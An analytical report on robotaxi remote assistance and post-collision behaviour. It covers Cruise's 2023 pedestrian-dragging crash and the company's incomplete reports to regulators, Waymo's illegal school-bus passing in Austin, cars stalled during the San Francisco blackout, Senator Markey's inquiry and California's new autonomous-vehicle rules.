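A passenger's stop request would probably have done little, because the ADS carries out such requests and was already looking for a place to stop. A rider who heard the woman could have told remote staff that someone was under the car, but probably not before it moved.

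Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. If a worker had taken two seconds to understand the scene and send a stop command, the command would have arrived about seven seconds after impact, when the car had already been slowing for more than a second.

Remote assistance staff could have made a difference if the car had waited for them, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least their approval before moving again. But it is uncertain what they would have decided. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Yet Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". Neither worker spoke to Quinn Emanuel,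 and Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen.

Remote staff were more useful after the car's final stop. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency responders used the car's audio link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman, whose leg was under a tyre. A bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called.

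### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Quinn Emanuel found that senior leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her, even though they knew it had then moved.

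Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA asked whether the ADS or a remote assistant could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise's team planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions, without mentioning the dragging. In three of the day's meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials did see it and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

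NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but the written report Cruise filed that day omitted the dragging, as did another report eight days later. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. In November 2024, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The charge concerned the written report, while much of Quinn Emanuel's finding rested on Cruise's attempts to show the video. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees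 and contractors but none of the regulators.

### The fleet keeps running, then stops

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people near or under them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the event an "edge case".

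Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. A regulator can halt a fleet over a fault only if it learns of the fault. The DMV said that on 3 October Cruise did not tell it about the dragging. Cruise says it tried to show the full video that day, and it had shared the video with the DMV by 16 October. The omission may therefore explain up to two weeks of the 22-day delay.

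In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that driverless cars had to receive before returning to service, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

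Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, Associated Press). The criminal case added a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme.

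The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the cost of keeping a fleet off the road. GM ended the robotaxi service in December 2024. It is unclear how much the crash contributed to that decision, since robotaxi companies were losing money even without such a crisis.

### When a car should stay still after a collision

Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the ADS knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone under the car. Waiting does little harm on a street with a 25 mph limit, and even a full minute stopped in the lane would have been far less harmful than dragging the pedestrian.

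Regulators and city officials also object when robotaxis stay still. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them clear the lane quickly. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters.

A reasonable rule would keep the car stopped after contact with anything that could be a person until a human has checked around and underneath the car. The exception would be when staying is plainly more dangerous, as on a railway crossing. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor knock from another car. If the ADS cannot tell which has happened, it should assume it has hit a person.

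US guidance on how automated vehicles should behave after a crash is still thin. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance listed the subject among 12 safety topics for developers to consider. The agency is now replacing that document, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists post-crash behaviour and remote assistance among the areas the new guidance will cover. The agency plans to release drafts topic by topic and take comments for a year, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.

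China published a mandatory standard in July 2026, which takes effect for new vehicle types a year later. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, the standard's fallback requirement for Level 3 systems is that the car should aim to stop at the roadside, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. That exception would not clearly have covered the Cruise car, because none of its equipment had failed. The EU's condition for moving again after a stop has a similar gap, because the vehicle's own checks can satisfy it, and the Cruise car's checks had missed the woman underneath.

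After Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, by contrast, a remote worker directed the car to the kerb. This shows that a human can decide whether a robotaxi moves after a collision, though a single case does not establish Waymo's general practice. The people around the car then depend on what that worker can see and on the worker's judgement.

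## Waymo in Austin, 2026: wrong advice from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The ADS sent a question about the bus to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The ADS had correctly stopped the car and moved off only after a human answered, whereas in Tempe and San Francisco the ADS made the dangerous mistake and no human corrected it in time.

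### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them for trouble. In Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, McNamara (2026) says the ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently continue by itself. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Others are for a path around an obstacle.

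Waymo's software passes the request to an available worker certified for that kind of task. The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected, as Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains. The worker can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed, though this takes time.

Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer. If cones stand in an odd pattern, for example, the ADS may send the worker a question about which lane they close. The worker can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car is on a narrow, blocked street, and the worker proposes a path into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to make room for a truck.

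While the ADS waits for an answer, it keeps control of the car and continues to interpret the scene. McNamara says it settles the vast majority of its requests before a worker replies. When an answer arrives, the ADS adds it to the information it uses for planning, and may reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a worker suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path. Waymo says it checks with every software release that the ADS still rejects unsafe paths. If the car cannot continue even with advice, it stays where it is and a roadside crew may have to collect it.

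This safeguard should work best for paths, because the ADS can check a proposed path against its own sensor data. A fact supplied by the worker is harder to check, since the ADS often requests help because it is uncertain about that fact. If the ADS accepts the worker's answer that a school bus has no active signals, it will treat driving past the bus as legal. Waymo's validation layer, which blocks illegal or dangerous trajectories, would probably allow the maneuver.

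### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The fullest account of the January incident is the preliminary report in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). East Oltorf Street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus belonging to the Austin Independent School District stopped in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The events then ran in this order:

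1. The Waymo car, an empty Jaguar travelling east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

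The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The order of events strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the car drove on because of the remote worker's answer. The ADS may have answered the question itself at about the same moment, as Waymo says it usually does, and a software fault had caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses in the autumn. The car's logs should show which explanation is right.

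The NTSB also hasn't explained why the worker answered "No". Network delay is an unlikely reason. The bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car left, so video that arrived a fraction of a second late would have shown the same scene.

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a worker who doubted either one would answer "No" to both. The four cars that had just driven past may also have made the bus look inactive. McNamara reports that Waymo judges its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers.

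### The other violations and the recall

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | A software release dated 20 August reaches most of Waymo's driverless cars |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first case caused by the release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
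| 5–17 November | Waymo installs corrected software in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two further incidents in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo explained the software fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS is designed to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the August release changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The filing attributes these cases entirely to software, but they resemble the January incident because in both the car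 stopped or began to stop for the bus and something then cancelled the stop.

The case that prompted the federal investigation happened in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. Nobody was supervising from inside the car. Because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

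In the most alarming case in Austin, a Waymo car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD described the case in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district wrote that five of the 19 violations it had recorded occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. This is weak evidence that the new software failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the five cars may not have received it.

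The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to the recall but kept its cars running during school hours because it believed the software fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

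A halt limited to those hours would have interrupted Waymo's service during some of its busiest periods, but it would have protected the children at once, whatever the cause. It would also have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. and which a fix for the August fault might not have prevented.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total (Ekbatani, 2026, in the same article).

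The new software may have reduced violations, but it did not stop them. Up to 20 November, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. It recorded five more in the next eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, but the schools were closed for part of that time, so the true improvement was smaller.

NHTSA's new inquiry, a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency has identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the violations, but it may still have lowered their rate per mile, because the period after it was far longer than the two months before it and Waymo's weekly mileage had roughly doubled by February.

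Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. But schools were closed for the summer during part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and decides to issue one.

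### Delay and the moving car

Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds in the US and 250 milliseconds abroad. The table shows what these delays mean when a hazard appears ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. It assumes that a remote worker is already watching the video, can send a command to brake, and needs 2.4 seconds to react, the average that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers without a warning.

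| Stage | Distance travelled, US centre | Distance travelled, centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the worker | 2.0 m | 3.4 m |
| Worker notices, decides and responds | 32.2 m | 32.2 m |
| Command reaches the car | 2.0 m | 3.4 m |
| Total before braking starts | 36 m | 39 m |

Even with no network delay, the car would travel 32 metres before it began to brake. Moving the worker from the Philippines to Michigan would reduce the distance travelled before braking by less than three metres. But Waymo's figures are medians, so half of all messages take longer, and a poor connection could make the difference much larger.

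The table also makes remote staff look faster than they are, because in practice nobody is watching when the hazard appears. The ADS has to send a request, and the worker has to open the scene and understand it. McNamara puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and the vehicle travels another 13 metres each second. Waymo therefore does not use remote assistance to avoid collisions and leaves emergency braking and steering to the ADS.

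A car that has already stopped travels no distance while it waits for advice, so remote advice suits a stationary car much better than an emergency. Waymo's Event Response Team could in principle move a stopped car, using a tool meant for getting it off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. At that speed, the car moves less than half a metre during a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds.

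Remote help can still be too slow for the people around a stationary car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin got into a Waymo Jaguar and drove it out of the way. The officer could do this because the car has a steering wheel and pedals.

### How busy the remote staff are

Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, including the Event Response Team. About half of the remote workforce is in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest is in two cities in the Philippines.

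With one worker for every 43 cars, the average workload is light. At Hubbard's California rate of 4.9 remotely assisted stops per 1,000 miles, Waymo's four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 such stops, or 117 an hour. Each worker would handle one every 36 minutes, plus cabin checks and other requests that don't involve a stop. The ratio is more likely to cause trouble when many cars need help at once.

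Remote workers also don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, the task at which Uber's safety driver failed. They deal with one short task at a time and can log out when tired. But they start each task with only a few seconds of video, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process. Someone who had watched the bus on East Oltorf Street pull up and put out its stop arms would have been much less likely to answer "No".

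### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

Three weeks after the incident, on 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told him that some of the company's remote staff worked overseas. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, also raised the issue, asking the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based staff (Carter, 2026).

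Senator Edward J. Markey's office published his findings on 31 March in the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines information from the report and the companies' letters.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
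| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Only at 2 mph, to clear a fast road |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

No federal standard limits these delays. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. The companies replied that their vehicles do not depend on a prompt answer. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if the worker never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office took such precautions as a sign that the vehicles rely on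 timely advice. A better reading is that they rely on it to continue the trip, since a vehicle that can pull over by itself does not need the worker's help to stop.

Some of the seven companies explained why they would not disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because its cars withdraw most of them. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed only that the share of its remote sessions spent helping cars around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026.

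Waymo is right that a raw count would be hard to interpret, since a cautious ADS sends more requests. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, which would avoid that problem. The share of answers that were wrong would be even more useful. If remote staff made a mistake at one assisted stop in 10,000, a fleet with 19,600 such stops a week would act on about two wrong answers a week, unless the ADS caught them. Waymo audits its remote sessions and withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake, so it presumably has some of the data needed to calculate an error rate.

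The report is most critical of Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo was the only company with staff overseas. It replied that it trains these workers in local road rules, retrains everyone every six months and gives the most complex tasks to US staff. Markey's office still argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for an exam on American rules.

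The office used the school bus case to support its criticism and asked whether the worker held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. It did not mention that, according to the NTSB, the worker was in Michigan. Waymo requires its remote staff to hold a driving licence, so this worker probably had a US one, and the connection from Michigan would normally have been among the faster ones. The question on the screen was also about what the worker could see, and answering it took little knowledge of traffic law.

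The worker who made this mistake was in Michigan, so bringing every overseas job back to the United States would not have prevented it. But one mistake does not show that overseas staff are equally reliable. They might do worse on questions that depend on local rules, and only error rates for each centre could show whether they do.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. When he published the report, his office announced that he would soon introduce a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they hold and how much delay is acceptable, and would require companies to report on their remote operations. The reporting requirement would have been the most relevant to the Austin case, if it covered wrong answers as well as the number of sessions. In December 2025, almost six weeks before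 the incident, NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain what part remote staff play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, and to hand over video of any case in which they were involved.

### Advice that cancelled a correct stop

Waymo describes its remote staff's role as "advice, not control". This is accurate in the physical sense, since the worker in Novi did not touch the steering, brakes or accelerator, and the ADS could still have stopped for a child who stepped out. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited the programme for Waymo in 2025 and examined whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. According to McNamara, TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo follows industry best practice for remote assistance.

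The newsletter Changing Lanes defends Waymo's system by comparing it to air traffic control, in which someone on the ground guides an aircraft without flying it. But pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions, so the comparison implies that remote workers have more authority than the word "advice" suggests.

Koopman goes much further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a single input can make someone a driver and that Waymo's cars arguably drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while they ask for help. The Level 2 claim is hard to reconcile with SAE International's definitions. A Level 2 driver must watch the road continually and take over after a failure. The worker in Novi did neither, and the car had stopped safely without help and could have stayed there.

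Koopman is nevertheless right that a person can determine what a car does without driving it. Once the Waymo car had stopped, the only decision that mattered was when to move again, and the remote worker's answer of "No" appears to have settled it. Markey's office therefore had good reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, at least when the advice is a false statement of fact. The incident does not show that Waymo's cars would follow a remote worker's suggested path into a pedestrian, whom their sensors could detect.

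The incident also doesn't show that remote assistance makes the cars less safe overall. Without a worker to consult, the ADS might have waited for the bus to leave, or misread the signals and gone anyway. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often remote staff keep a car from making a mistake. Human drivers are also a poor standard here, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The case supports treating the remote worker's two possible answers differently. If the worker wrongly says that the bus's signals are active, the car waits a little longer than it needs to, but a wrong "No" can send it past the bus while children are crossing. The ADS could therefore accept a "Yes" immediately but require more evidence before acting on a "No".

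A second worker's opinion would help only partly, because two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake. It would be safer to keep the car still until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded and the lights are off. Waymo's November update had already set the ADS to prioritize waiting for a school bus over clearing the road. The same priority could apply to a remote worker's answer, except when a bus has broken down with its stop arms out. A worker could confirm the breakdown by speaking to the driver or the school district.

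## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and stalled cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local power company, blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic signals. Waymo cars sent remote workers so many requests that the replies came minutes late. Some of the waiting cars blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews. The problem was different in Austin about three weeks later, when a remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer.

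Waymo at first declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline, the number of cars in the area and the number of stops, but not the number of cars that stalled. San Francisco's transport, fire, police and emergency departments gave their own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

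### Why the cars waited

A Waymo car that requests confirmation before treating a dark signal as a four-way stop stays where it is until a remote worker replies. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The caution makes sense, because a car that mistook a working red light for a dead one could drive into cross traffic.

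The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the ADS could usually handle them. The two accounts together give this order of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars start to meet dark signals, without notable trouble by the company's account |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
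| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:36 p.m. | The first crew reaches a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks a later one |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time |

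The city's records of one blocked street and some early phone calls suggest that the trouble began before 5 p.m., though most cars may have handled the outage until then. Waymo does not explain why requests rose when they did. The sun set at about 4:55 p.m., and darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

### How the questions piled up

Suppose 3,000 cars, roughly Waymo's whole fleet, each send one question at the same moment. If each question takes 20 seconds and 70 people answer, the work comes to 60,000 seconds, or 857 seconds per person. The last car in such a queue gets its answer after about 14 minutes, and the average car after about seven.

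Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. The table shows the same calculation for these cars, using assumed answering times and staff numbers.

| Cars, each with one question | Seconds per answer | People answering | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20 | 70 | 14 minutes |
| 829 | 20 | 70 | 4 minutes |
| 829 | 60 | 70 | 12 minutes |
| 829 | 60 | 20 | 41 minutes |

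At 20 seconds an answer, 70 people could have answered one question for each of the 7,000 dark signals in 33 minutes. The questions would have been spread over many hours, so there should have been little delay. One or more of these assumptions must therefore be too generous. Workers may have needed much longer to judge a dark junction on video, or the cars may have sent several requests at each one. Waymo also certifies its remote staff by type of task, so perhaps only some of them could answer. The figure of 70 also dates from early 2026, after the blackout.

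Cars waiting for help also take up road space, unlike callers in a phone queue. A stopped Waymo at the front of a lane holds up everyone behind it. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

### How long the streets were blocked

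The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot continue without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or about 1.9 per car. Some news reports misreported this as 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number in the area.

The stops total at least 53 hours, but the figure could be far higher because Waymo did not say how long each one lasted. The total could also overstate the effect of the dark signals. Waymo warns that its count includes stops in ordinary congestion, and that reviewers would have to examine each stop to be sure the car had needed help.

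More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. At most 64 needed someone to collect the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are far too low because its staff were busy keeping services running.

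Most reports of stalled cars came after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the street still needed an answer from remote staff, a clear road or a person to collect them. Suspending service earlier would have left fewer cars to clear. Waymo had a reason to consider this by 3 p.m., when it was already calling cars back because of its own power cuts.

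Dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They made 31 calls to its first responder hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* recounts.

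The size of the blackout does not fully explain the hotline's failure. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in that region then have strong evidence that a signal is really dark and send fewer requests, so one decision by a person can replace thousands of nearly identical ones.

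The drawback is that staff check fewer of the car's judgements. If the ADS missed a lit signal inside the marked region, it might now proceed where it would previously have waited. The marker is still a sensible trade-off, because overloaded staff were not checking in time anyway.

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned the company's reliance on workers in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, KQED reported. He was probably right, because the cars were waiting for a free worker, not for the network. Jain also said that Waymo can add remote staff to meet demand, but this is less convincing because it did not do so in time in December.

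Later stoppages had causes that a blackout marker does not address. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a firework display in the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby lost mobile phone service, but it is unclear whether the cars also lost their connection. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants cannot free 100 cars at once.

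In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after flooded streets stopped several cars and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 18 November). Before the next storms, the company suspended all rides in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This left passengers without the service, but it kept cars from blocking flooded streets or adding to a queue of questions.

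### How responders move a stalled car

When remote staff cannot get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) covers the Jaguar, which has a steering wheel and pedals. A version that Waymo filed in Texas divides the work among three teams. Remote assistance passes an emergency responder's request to the Event Response Team, whose staff talk to the responder and explain how to take control of the car. Roadside assistance staff go to the scene and can move the car themselves.

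SFMTA's description of firefighters' practice and a training bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024), near Los Angeles, give the steps:

1. A firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals.
2. If that fails, the responder contacts Waymo through the car's exterior speaker and microphone, by calling the hotline, or by pressing a disengage button on the steering wheel. The button is inside, so it is of no use until the responder can get in.
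3. The responder gives their identity and, on the hotline, the car's number plate or location.
4. Waymo's staff confirm that the car will stay stopped. They may try to reposition it remotely.
5. If they cannot, the responder asks them to authorise manual mode.
6. Once the ADS has disengaged, the responder drives the car out of the road.

Driving a stalled car out of the way may take less than a minute, but reaching someone who can authorise it may take longer. City staff first called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. about the car blocking the ambulance that had set out at 5:14, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. During the fire near Grant Avenue, a dispatcher called at 5:43 to have a car removed and was still on hold ten minutes later.

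Even with a steering wheel, responders therefore could not override a car independently of Waymo, because they needed its permission to drive. The same surge that stopped the cars had also filled Waymo's phone lines. The city documented at least four incidents in which responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. If every takeover required authorisation, Waymo should have a record of each, so either its records are incomplete or responders moved some cars another way.

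Manual mode also has physical limits. If an airbag has deployed, the Jaguar's electric drive shuts down and a responder cannot drive it away. A flat battery, like those in the Presidio, also immobilizes the car.

### What California now requires

California had passed a law on these problems, AB 1777, in 2024, before the blackout. The DMV adopted detailed rules in April 2026, and some took effect later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describe the main requirements:

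| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Emergency hotline | From 1 July 2026, remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads |
| Voice link at the car | Responders must be able to reach such staff within 30 seconds |
| Order to clear an area | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message |
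| Remote staff | They must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow responders' instructions |
| Manual override | If a car has such a system, responders must have access to it and remote staff must help them use it |
| Stalled cars | The company must report how long a car blocked a lane, what staff tried, and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle |

The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. It would have helped the ambulance less, because answering a call promptly does not bring a field team any sooner. The two-minute limit covers when the company instructs its cars, not when they leave. A car that is boxed in or has lost its data connection may still be inside the area long afterwards.

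These orders could still have kept more cars away from the Grant Avenue fire. The city had sent companies messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car blocked the street anyway. In March, a Waymo manager would not commit to feeding such messages directly into the company's software. Under the new rules, companies must act on an official's order, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the order.

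The reporting rule excludes most of the stops during the blackout. It defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. At most 64 of the 1,593 stops would meet that definition. The rule would not cover a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while it waited for an answer and then drove off. The CPUC's two-minute count includes such stops, but Waymo generally treats that data as confidential and agreed to release the December figures only as an exception. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims so that the city can see where cars block its streets and for how long.

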